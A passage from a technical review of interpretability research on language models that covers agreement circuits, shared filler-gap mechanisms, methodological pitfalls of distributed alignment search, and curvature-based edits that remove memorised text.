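| 36 new verb pairs | "runs" or "run" | – | 85% |
| Place named first | "At the office, the guard near the doctors" | – | 85% |
| Adverb before the verb | "The guard near the doctors often" | – | 42% |

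The scores for new nouns and verbs are close to the original scores, which is hard to explain if the circuit retrieves stored phrases. The circuit's activations also transfer between sentence types. Copying them from a sentence with a subject relative clause into one with a prepositional phrase gave a sufficiency of 97%. Copying them from a sentence with no second noun gave only 59%, which fits the idea that the model handles agreement partly differently when the subject and verb are adjacent.

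The relative clauses are an easier test than they appear because the second noun in them is always singular, so a plural noun never comes between a singular subject and its verb, the way "cabinets" does in "The key to the cabinets".

The natural text also varies little in structure. It consists of 80 sentence openings from WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles. All begin with "The" followed directly by the subject, and nearly all continue with a prepositional phrase, as in the original template. The test shows that the circuit works with ordinary vocabulary and longer phrases, but gives little evidence of whether it works with new kinds of sentence.

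The adverb result matters most for the study of rewording. Adding "often" leaves the subject and its number unchanged, and the model still chose the correct verb, with gaps of +3.70 and −3.87. But swapping the circuit's activations moved the gap only to +0.56, so on average the model kept its original preference. Some other part of the model must have produced much of the correct behaviour. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons at the last position work only when that position holds a noun. A model can therefore pass a rewording test while relying much less on the circuit that explained its answer to the original wording.

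### Errors with attractors

Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end of training, or from 2 failed pairs in 192 to 10. The final model's errors occur when the second noun differs in number from the subject. Over the same period, the average agreement gap rose from 3.21 to 3.48, meaning the model's average preference for the correct verb grew stronger even though it failed on more pairs.

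Necessity and sufficiency are calculated from average gaps, so they mostly reflect the 182 pairs that the model gets right. Yao and colleagues don't report what the circuit does in the other ten, but the model's design limits the possibilities.

The attractor can't interfere with the first job, because these models process text from left to right. Their activations at "key", including those of the ten plural detectors, are identical in "The key to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets". Any effect of the attractor must arise later, when the head collects the number or when later neurons turn it into a choice of verb.

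The head may be collecting information from the wrong noun. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) takes this view of attractor effects in general, and predicts a stronger effect the more attention a model gives to the attractor relative to the subject.

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested what happens when attention goes to the wrong noun. Earlier work had identified four heads in GPT-2 small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. Timkey and Linzen forced all four to attend only to the other noun. They then measured which noun the model treated as the subject by comparing possible next words. After "The woman by the window is", for example, "amused" fits the woman and "dusty" fits the window. Their score is

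subject preference = (P_full − P_other) / (P_subject − P_other)

Here P is the probability of "amused" when the only choices are "amused" and "dusty". P_full comes from the whole phrase, P_subject from "The woman is" and P_other from "The window is". If these are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71.

The average score was 0.94 before the intervention and 0.72 after it, so the model still mostly treated the first noun as the subject. Redirecting four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of simulations, too many to conclude that the four chosen heads are special. On a second measure, which used the probabilities of all possible next words, random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5%.

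This makes misdirected attention less likely to be the whole explanation, but the two studies differ in several ways. Timkey and Linzen chose heads based on where they attend, while Yao and colleagues chose a head based on its effect on the verb. In the GPT-2 test, the verb also came before the word being predicted, so the test concerned that word's meaning rather than agreement.

Alternatively, the head may deliver the correct number, but something else outweighs it. In "The key to the cabinets", the last position already carries the plural of the attractor, "cabinets", so later layers receive both singular and plural signals there. If the plural signal outweighs the singular one, the model fails even though the circuit works correctly.

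The two sentences in each of Yao and colleagues' pairs contain the same second noun, so patching between them can't distinguish these explanations. A researcher would need pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets", where the model chooses the right verb after the first and the wrong one after the second. She could then read the head's number direction in the failed sentence. If it still indicates a singular subject, the error comes from how the model combines that signal with others. If it indicates a plural, the head has taken the number from the wrong noun.

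Finlayson and colleagues had already recommended studying errors in this way. They also found that a second noun between subject and verb weakened GPT-2's preference for the correct verb form, even when the two nouns matched in number. The preference weakened more when they didn't match, so a conflicting number explains only part of the effect. Two adverbs had little effect, although they put just as many words between subject and verb.

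### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

English has other kinds of agreement, such as between "these" and "books" or between "Mary" and "herself". If a model has a general mechanism for agreement, the same components might handle all of them. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) tested this in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using the 67 sets of minimal pairs in BLiMP.

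A unit in this study is one number in the residual stream after one layer. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers with 2,560 numbers each, or 87,040 units. For each set of pairs, the team recorded every unit's absolute activation at the end of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They ranked the units by a t-statistic (the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error) and kept the top 1%.

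The selection was stable. When the team split each set in half and repeated the procedure on each half, the two selections shared 63% to 95% of their units, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

The units selected for different kinds of agreement also overlapped. On average, 15% to 23% of the units selected for one kind were also selected for another, but only 6% to 8% were also selected for a grammatical phenomenon that doesn't involve agreement. Other linguistic groupings, such as sentences with quantifiers, had little overlap even within the group. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 sets.

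Some of the agreement units may respond to unexpected words and not to agreement as such. As a control, the team replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which made the meaning odd but left the grammar intact. Of the units that responded to these changes, 13% were also agreement units. This overlap is close to the lower end of the range between kinds of agreement, and higher than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. The method would pick up units that respond to unexpected words because it compares activations at the end of a sentence, after the model has processed the error.

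To test whether the units matter, the team set them to zero and measured accuracy on pairs they hadn't used for the selection. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop for the selected units ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek. The gap between selected and random units was smaller when the team replaced the activations with an overall average instead of zero. Accuracy then fell by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones.

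This test shows that units selected for a phenomenon contribute to it, at least in some models, but not that shared units serve the same function in several kinds of agreement. To test that, the team would have had to remove the units for subject-verb agreement and measure the effect on agreement in phrases such as "these books". The team describes its analyses as primarily correlational.

Overlap can't settle the question because one unit can take part in several calculations. If two units have the values a and b, one later component might read a + b and another a − b. Both components use the same two units, yet an edit that changes a + b can leave a − b unchanged. Low overlap is equally ambiguous, since a shared signal spread thinly over thousands of units might not put any of them in the top 1%. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) used a different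 method on GPT-2 small and found very little overlap between the circuit for a subject's number and the circuit for the number of the noun that a pronoun refers to.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the comparison in Russian and Chinese with Gemma, and some kinds of agreement again formed the most coherent groups. Of the agreement units for English, 10% were also agreement units for Russian and 2% for Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement. Related languages also tend to share words, endings and writing systems, so grammar may not be the only reason for the overlap.

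### Grammatical features and word detectors

A garden-path sentence leads readers towards one structure and then turns out to have another. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, making the bill the thing signed, or with "was", making the bill the subject of a new clause. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2025) used such sentences to test whether models rely on grammatical features or on spurious ones unrelated to structure.

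They searched Pythia-70M for the sparse autoencoder features that most affected the choice between the two continuations. In the early layers, most of these features detected single words, and one responded only to "the". That feature affected the choice even though "the" gives no reason to prefer either structure. Features in later layers responded to subjects, objects or the ends of clauses. Some features had no clear interpretation.

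To test the grammatical features, Hanna and Mueller turned the subject detectors up and the object detectors off at the last noun, and adjusted the features for clause endings. The model's preference switched from the comma to "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. They used a strength of 2.0 for the features they turned up, while the relevant features averaged 0.27 to 0.41 on the ambiguous sentences. The experiment shows that the features can determine the choice, but not how much they contribute at their usual strength.

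The circuits were also incomplete. Their faithfulness was 3.48 for sentences like the one about the politician and 0.20 for a second type, such as "The guitarist knew the song". The 3.48 suggests that the first circuit left out features with the opposite effect.

Features for both structures were active at the same time, with more than half of each group active on average. A model can therefore represent the correct structure and still give an answer based on a different one. This resembles the second explanation for attractor errors, in which the correct signal is present but too weak.

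In the study's last experiment, Hanna and Mueller gave Gemma 2 2B complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled", in which someone fed the chicken to the boy, and asked "Did the boy feed the chicken?" The model answered 71% to 83% of such questions correctly, depending on the sentence type. But the features behind its answers barely overlapped with the grammatical features it had used to continue the sentences. Many simply promoted "Yes" or "No", including some that respond to phrases like "Of course". Changing the grammatical features had little effect on its accuracy. Evidence that a model uses grammar to predict the next word therefore doesn't show that it uses grammar to answer a question about the same sentence.

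### How abstract is the mechanism?

The evidence for abstract structure is strongest for the representation of number. In Pythia-1B, the same few neurons and a single direction handle nouns and verbs that were not used to find them. But the new nouns were ordinary English words, and many of them had probably appeared with singular and plural verbs in the training data.

Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, removed that possibility. They added a pair of invented nouns to two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images and text. During training, identical captions accompanied pictures of one creature or of several, so only the pictures showed which noun was singular and which was plural. Training changed only the vectors of the two new words.

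Both versions then chose the correct verb for the new nouns more often than chance, even with three attractors in between, though less often than for real nouns. Mechanisms the researchers had located before adding the nouns also worked for the new ones. The model can't have stored these nouns together with their verbs, so it must have connected them to a representation of number it already had. These models use the same vector to recognise a word and to predict it, which may have helped, because learning to predict the plural noun from a picture of several creatures also changes how the model processes that noun as a subject.

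There is less evidence that the mechanism identifies subjects by an abstract relation. Yao and colleagues show that the head in layer 13 takes number from the subject, either directly or by way of the preposition, but not how the model determines which noun is the subject. It can't simply pick the first noun, because "office" comes before "guard" in the sentences that name a place first. But picking the first noun after any opening phrase such as "At the office" would give the right answer in every test in the table. That rule would fail on "The cabinets' key", but none of the tests of the circuit includes a possessive like this.

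## Whether one grammatical mechanism serves many constructions

In "I know what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate", the thing eaten comes before the verb instead of after it. Linguists call the early word or phrase ("what" or "the gazelle") the filler, the empty place after "ate" the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. A language model needs this link to predict the next word, because "I know who the man liked" can end there, but "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him".

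A model could get this pair right without using grammar, because "who" near the start of a sentence is a good cue for a full stop after the verb. That cue is missing from "It was the boy that the man liked". If researchers can take the internal state that signals a gap in one construction and insert it into the other, and the model then continues the sentence correctly, the state probably represents something the two constructions share. High accuracy within one construction can't show this. A shared mechanism would also matter for rewording, since a paraphrase can turn "What did the lion eat?" into "What was it that the lion ate?"

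### Swapping a single direction

Most of these studies use distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that found the number direction in the agreement circuit. It replaces an activation's value along one direction only:

new b = b + [(s − b) · a] a

Here b is an activation from the sentence the model is processing (the base), s is the matching activation from another sentence (the source), and a is a direction of length 1. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Training adjusts a to make the source sentence's continuation as probable as possible after the swap, while the model's weights stay fixed.

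Suppose activations have only two numbers, with base b = (1, 2), source s = (6, 2) and direction a = (0.6, 0.8). The difference s − b is (5, 0), and its dot product with a is 3. Adding 3a = (1.8, 2.4) to b gives (2.8, 4.4). This new vector matches the source along a (both are 5.2) and matches the base at right angles to a. Its second number is 4.4, although it was 2 in both sentences. A swap along a slanted direction can therefore produce values that neither input produced, which matters for the main objection to this method.

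### Seven constructions

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) applied DAS to Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used seven constructions, each with a matching version that has no gap.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | . / him |
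| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked | . / him |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | ? / him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | was / him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | . / the |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | was / it |
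| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | . / the |

The study added two controls without a filler-gap dependency. One was subject-verb agreement across a similar distance. The other contrasted verbs that need an object, such as "liked", with verbs that don't, such as "ran", so its possible continuations were also "him" and a full stop.

Their odds score measures how far a swap moves the model from the base sentence's continuation to the source's. If the base calls for "him" and the source for a full stop, it is

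odds = log [P(him) / P(.)] before the swap + log [P(.) / P(him)] after it

If "him" has a probability of 0.4 and the full stop 0.1, and the swap reverses these probabilities, the score is log 4 + log 4 = 2.8. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect, and a score of 9 means it changed the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of about 8,000.

The team learned directions from six constructions and tested them on the seventh, at every layer and position. At every position in single-clause sentences, the directions transferred significantly more strongly to the held-out construction than to either control.

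They also varied animacy, meaning whether the filler was a person ("who") or a thing ("what"). Standard accounts of filler-gap grammar treat the two alike. The table gives the average odds scores implied by their regression for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, using the best layer at each position.

| Position of the swap | Construction used in training, same animacy | Construction used in training, different animacy | Held-out construction, same animacy | Held-out construction, different animacy |
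|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Verb | 11.6 | 7.1 | 10.8 | 6.8 |

At the verb, moving to a new construction lowers the score by less than one point, which isn't statistically significant. Changing "who" to "what" lowers it by about four points. The larger models show the same animacy effect, at 4.4 and 4.9 points. Most of the effect survives both changes, so the mechanism is partly abstract, but it is also partly tied to words, because the effect weakens when only the kind of filler changes.

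The words the mechanism depends on are harder to identify. The sentences about things also differ from those about people in their verbs ("built" instead of "liked") and usually in their continuations ("it" instead of "him"). A direction trained on sentences about people might work partly by making "him" less likely, which would help less when the word to suppress is "it". Boguraev and colleagues compare the effect to the "lexical boost" in speakers, who reuse a sentence structure more readily when it comes with the same words. Some dependence on particular words is therefore compatible with having a grammar.

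Transfer was weaker when a clause came between the filler and the gap, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Directions learned from one-clause sentences worked up to "the nurse", before anything in the sentence shows that a second clause is coming. The effect fell sharply at "said" and recovered gradually, with clear transfer again at "liked". If the mechanism applied the same steps in every clause, the effect should not have faded in the middle. But verbs like "said" never appeared in the training sentences, so unfamiliar words could explain part of the fall.

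### When the mechanism is blocked

In linguistics, islands are structures that don't allow a gap inside them, such as joined verb phrases. "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong, although its meaning is easy to guess. But "I know what she looked down and saw" sounds fine, so the words affect whether the structure is an island.

Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, tested 25 models on 33 such verb phrases that people had rated for acceptability. They measured how strongly each model expected a gap:

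licensing = [S(it | what) − S(it | that)] − [S(. | what) − S(. | that)]

S is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. The score is high if replacing "that" with "what" makes "it" more surprising and a full stop less surprising. The score's correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across models.

Boguraev and Mahowald then learned filler-gap directions from ordinary sentences such as "I saw what she got" in three small models, GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2-0.5B. Swaps using these directions worked better in joined verb phrases with higher licensing scores. They conclude that the models use their general filler-gap mechanism in these phrases and that islands block it to varying degrees.

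Part of this correlation comes from how the two scores are defined. If a swap replaced everything that differs between the "what" and "that" versions, its odds score would equal the licensing score. A direction carrying any fixed share of that difference would therefore produce a correlation. The stronger evidence for a shared mechanism is that directions learned without any joined verb phrases worked on the acceptable ones at all.

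To find what causes the blocking, they learned another direction from pairs of acceptable and unacceptable phrases. The positions of all 33 phrases along it, including those left out of training, correlated with their licensing scores. They then ran GPT-2 on 100,000 short passages from old books. Passages like "crept up and stolen" fell near the acceptable end of the direction, and passages like "meat and bread" fell near the unacceptable end. The researchers suggest that the model represents two senses of "and", one that links steps in a single event and one that lists things.

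A surface cue could produce the same pattern. In the phrases Boguraev and Mahowald print, "and" tends to follow a word like "down" or "back" when the gap is acceptable, and a noun like "art" or "whiskey" when it isn't. The book passages differ in the same way. Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that they can't rule out such correlates. In their check on 16 phrases, a simple classifier given only average word vectors for the first verb phrase predicted acceptability with 100% accuracy. The model may therefore be using either the relation between two events or the words that usually accompany that relation.

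### Learning from a child's amount of text

The Pythia models were trained on far more text than any child hears. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) repeated the transfer test on a small model trained on about 100 million words from sources such as transcribed speech, children's television subtitles and simplified encyclopedia articles. That is roughly as much language as an English-speaking child has encountered by age 12. They compared direct questions, which are common, with topicalisation ("The author, the teacher liked"), which is almost absent from speech to children.

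| Direction learned from | Tested on | Odds score at 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.6 |
| Topicalisation | Topicalisation | 9.8 |
| Topicalisation | Questions | 7.8 |
| Questions | Topicalisation | 6.2 |

The two constructions shared much of the mechanism, but directions worked best on the construction they came from. Matching animacy again helped, by 0.67 points. Desai and Nair had expected more transfer from the common construction to the rare one, as Boguraev and colleagues had tended to find, but they found the opposite. The difference disappeared when the model trained for longer, so frequency alone doesn't determine which way transfer is stronger.

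At 10 million words, which corresponds to ages two to five, the odds score was only about 3, but children show sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies by about 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that people need built-in assumptions about language to learn so quickly. The comparison is loose, because a score of 3 doesn't correspond to any particular level of behaviour in a child. However, behavioural tests also suggest that children learn from less language than models do. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) cites evidence that children respond to some islands from age three, while models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two types of island under strict testing.

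### Could the method create the structure it finds?

DAS searches for a direction that produces the effect the researcher is looking for, so success may reveal more about the search than about the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and combines them:

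hidden = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

Only the third hidden value carries information to the output. The first varies with x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

The researcher now swaps along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines the first two values and leaves out the third. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, as if the researcher had found where the network stores x. But the swap used the variation in the first value to make the second nonzero, creating a route to the output that the network never uses.

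The same thing happened when GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the right name. Makelov and colleagues learned a direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant. Swapping activations along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed a similar check. Swapping along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% after they removed the corresponding part.

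MLP layers are especially prone to the illusion because they have more neurons than outputs. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons feed into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Boguraev and colleagues swapped directions in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. Boguraev and Mahowald also swapped directions inside MLP layers, and their finding that these layers are widely involved in filler-gap processing would need to be checked for the illusion.

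DAS assumes that a model stores a variable along straight directions, but a network might encode it in a curved or more complicated way. Researchers could allow for this by transforming the activations with a reversible function, swapping values and transforming back. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the function, any network can be matched to any algorithm for a task it solves.

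The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every output is reachable from every layer. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Under these conditions, a complicated enough function can identify the inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and return an activation that makes the network give that answer. The function then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

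Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice when they tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the name task. The hypothesised algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible function, the swaps produced the algorithm's answer on 100% of test examples, even in untrained models with random weights. Linear functions came close to this only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

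### Three safeguards

Restricting the search to linear functions, and especially to a single direction, makes it much harder for the search itself to produce the effect. Earlier studies still found that linear DAS can produce effects in models with random weights, so Boguraev and Mahowald trained a second direction on the same sentences with the two continuations reversed, and subtracted its score. This serves the same purpose as the control tasks for probes. The restriction can also hide real structure if the model encodes a variable nonlinearly.

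Testing on new material is another safeguard, but new examples are not always enough. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, the function was tested on new examples and still scored 100% on random models. Boguraev and colleagues used a harder test, holding out whole constructions, but the constructions had similar templates and shared some vocabulary.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) studied the same seven constructions in Pythia-1B, then tested with different templates and entirely different words. The directions that DAS had learned did not generalise, but ordinary patching of whole components, which involves no training, gave consistent results on old and new material. For all seven constructions, the same three attention heads in layers 7 and 9 contributed most at the final word. The pattern was different in a control task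 where the model had to name a capital city's country. The patching results therefore still support a shared mechanism for the seven constructions.

They also applied the method to eight constructions that allow words like "any" and "ever", which sound natural after "No student has" but odd after "The student has". The important components differed between constructions, so patching doesn't automatically produce the agreement between the seven filler-gap constructions.

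When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the three heads' outputs by up to 1.5, accuracy on the filler-gap sentences in BLiMP generally rose, except where it was already near its maximum. Subject-verb agreement also improved, but only in sentences where a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb. The heads may therefore have a general role in carrying grammatical information over a distance. The agreement circuit in the same model uses a different head, in layer 13.

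The remaining safeguard is to repeat the analysis on an untrained model, where any effect must come from the method. Desai and Nair come close with their earliest version, trained on one million words, where the average score was about 0.8. Boguraev and colleagues don't report an untrained control, but a later study of the same sentences does.

### Training on one example and tracing the effect

In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) perturb a model's weights by fine-tuning it on a single example, then measure which other answers change. This avoids searching for directions. They might, for example, train a model to prefer the made-up word "glam" to "duck" in "A duck quacks". If "glam" then becomes more likely in other sentences about the bird but not in sentences about ducking under a branch, the model must treat the two senses differently.

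For filler-gap dependencies, they trained Pythia-1.4B to continue "I know who the man liked" with "him" instead of a full stop. They then checked whether the model also began to make the equivalent mistake in other constructions, such as following "Who the man liked" with "it" instead of "was".

Rozner and Shain's design addresses a weakness they found in Boguraev and colleagues' study. Some constructions have the same possible next words, such as "was" after both relative clauses and pseudo-clefts, which could increase transfer between them. The agreement control shares no possible next words at the gap with those two constructions, so low transfer to it proves little. Boguraev and colleagues' other control shares next words with several constructions, so this overlap can't explain all of their result. Rozner and Shain used different next words in training and testing. They also subtracted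 the change in each construction's version without a gap ("That the man liked"), which has nearly the same wording and the same possible next words.

The table shows what remained after this subtraction, measured as a change in log odds.

| Training and test sentences | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Both about people | 1.36 | 0.01 |
| Both about things | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| One about each | 0.77 | 0.00 |
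| Both with an extra clause | 1.36 | 0.00 |
| Both without an extra clause | 1.12 | 0.02 |
| One of each | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The untrained model shows essentially no transfer, so the method isn't creating the effect. When animacy is mismatched, the trained model keeps about two thirds of the transfer. The odds scores from DAS at the verb give nearly the same share, although the two methods have little in common. This makes it more likely that the dependence on words comes from the model rather than from the methods.

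The methods' results differ more when a clause is added. Rozner and Shain find that just over half of the transfer remains when only one of the sentences has an extra clause, which they consider substantial. DAS tests for the same direction at matching positions, while the tracer only requires the two sentences to depend on some of the same weights. A model that represents the link differently across an extra clause could therefore appear inconsistent under DAS but consistent under the tracer.

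Versions of the model saved during training show a shift from relying on cues to relying on structure. Up to step 512, training on one example affected sentences with and without a gap about equally, and the effect was strongest between constructions with the same possible next words. From about step 2,000, the effect spread more to sentences with a gap than to those without. If Rozner and Shain had tested only sentences with a gap, the early version would also have appeared to have a shared filler-gap mechanism.

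The tracer depends partly on the researchers' expectations, because Rozner and Shain chose the learning rate and number of training steps that best separated filler-gap sentences from the two older controls on other data. They didn't use the versions without a gap to make that choice, which makes the comparison with those versions more convincing. Fine-tuning also changed weights throughout the model, so the results don't show which components the constructions share. Training only particular heads, such as those Kumon and Yanaka identified, would test whether the two methods have found the same mechanism.

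## Finding memorised material inside the model

The grammar experiments searched for mechanisms that work across many sentences. Researchers have also tried to locate the material a model has memorised. If they succeeded, they could remove it and see which correct answers disappear.

Memorised material can take several forms. A model may recite a passage word for word. It may recall a fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, which it can express in many ways but can't derive by reasoning. Or it may apply a narrow rule of thumb, such as favouring answers between 150 and 180 for certain subtractions, which covers some new cases but not the whole task. Recitation should be the most sensitive to rewording, because it depends on the exact text. The model should still be able to recall a fact after rewording, as long as it can identify what the question is about.

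Recitation is also the easiest to measure. In the usual test, a model receives the first k tokens of a training passage, and the passage counts as memorised if the model's most probable continuation matches the next k tokens exactly. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses this test and reports that removing redundant attention heads suppresses recitation. With the loss-curvature method, researchers look for memorised material in the weights themselves.

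### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Curvature measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in a particular direction:

increase in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × change²

A change of 0.1 raises the loss by 1 when the curvature is 200, but by only 0.01 when the curvature is 2.

Earlier studies had found high curvature around individual memorised examples, meaning that a small change to particular weights destroys the memory. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) argue that the pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many examples. Each memorised passage depends on its own direction in weight space, which hardly matters to any other passage. The table shows this with invented numbers.

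| Direction in the weights | Passages that use it | Curvature on those passages | Average over a million passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | all | 2 | 2 |
| Memorised | one | 20,000 | 0.02 |

The memorised direction has 10,000 times the curvature of a shared direction on its own passage, but only a hundredth of the curvature on average. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove many memories at once and leave shared abilities mostly intact.

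Calculating the curvature of a large model exactly is impractical, because the full matrix has as many entries as the square of the number of weights. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each weight matrix W separately:

1. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens. For each token they recorded a, the vector entering W, and g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector leaving W.
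2. They averaged the products aaᵀ and ggᵀ to get two smaller matrices, A and G.
3. They split A into input directions vⱼ with strengths μⱼ, and G into output directions uᵢ with strengths λᵢ. The estimated curvature of each pair is λᵢμⱼ.
4. They rewrote W as a sum over all pairs, W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
5. They kept the pairs with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest.

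Suppose the output strengths are 4 and 1 and the input strengths are 3 and 1. The four pairs have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first pair alone reaches 60% of that total, so the edit removes the other three.

The researchers applied this to MLP layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B. They tested it on passages from the model's training text and on famous historical quotations. Before the edit, the model could recite nearly all of them. The table compares their edit with two others. The trained mask switches off weights selected by training on examples of memorised passages. The singular-value edit removes the smallest components of the weight matrices without measuring curvature.

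| Edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Trained mask | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Unlike the trained mask, the curvature edit works on quotations it was not tuned for. But the singular-value edit does almost as well, so the loss of recitation is weak evidence that curvature in particular identifies memories. Measurements from before the edit are better evidence. At layer 22, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

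The edit also left some of the memorised text recoverable. The edited model's exact recitations averaged 6.6 tokens, but this rose to 13.3 in a stress test with positional changes to the prompts.

### Why arithmetic suffers

Merullo and colleagues then measured how much of its original performance the edited model kept on other tasks.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
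| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

In one GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model wrote exactly the same steps as the original model until the last sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. In this case, the edit damaged the model's arithmetic but not its plan for solving the problem.

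The researchers also give a logic problem that the edit appeared to fix. The expression "False or not (True) and False" is false, and only the edited model answered correctly. But it still wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true, and it reached the right answer only because it then joined the two parts with "and" instead of "or".

The researchers suggest that the model may have memorised individual sums, or that precise calculation may need directions that few other tasks use. They also acknowledge that these directions could contain a sophisticated method. In the table, the edit harmed arithmetic more than recalled facts. This is a reason to doubt that the edit ranks abilities by how much they depend on memory, because addition follows a rule and the name of a chief executive has to be memorised.

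Frequency of use may partly explain this. Suppose a general addition mechanism is active in one passage in a thousand, and its curvature there is 20. Its average curvature is then 0.02, the same as for the memorised passage in the earlier example, so the edit would treat the two alike. The results for facts fit this account. The edit hardly changed accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78%.

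Low average curvature is therefore a sign of rare use, which can have causes other than memorisation. The edit should preserve a grammatical rule that applies in most sentences, such as subject-verb agreement, but it might remove a rule for a rare construction, such as topicalisation, even if that rule is fully abstract.

### Testing the method on known memories

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the method on networks small enough to calculate each layer's curvature matrix without the K-FAC approximation. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs and 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. When they kept only the 45 or so directions of highest curvature in the first layer, the classifier had nearly full accuracy on the photographs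 but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as they kept more directions, so the method did not separate the two.

They also trained a classifier with wrong labels on 10% of the photographs. When they measured curvature on only the correctly labelled photographs, the sharpest directions favoured the true labels. When they included the wrongly labelled photographs, the separation weakened in some layers and broke down for the network as a whole. This is a practical problem for anyone looking for unknown memorised examples, because those examples can't be removed from the sample beforehand.

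Bernstein and colleagues used a simple linear model to calculate when the edit also removes useful information. It has r useful features, d irrelevant ones with a variance of 1, and n training examples. A useful feature becomes mixed up with the irrelevant ones if its variance is below

1 + √(d / (n − r))

With 10 useful features, 100 irrelevant ones and 410 examples, the variance threshold is 1.5, so a useful feature with a variance of 1.2 would probably be lost along with the memorised noise.

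Removing memorised material can also improve performance on new tasks. In small transformers that had overfitted to a fixed set of regression tasks, the same kind of edit to an MLP layer closed about half the gap to the best performance before overfitting. Editing the attention layer in the same block only made performance worse.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

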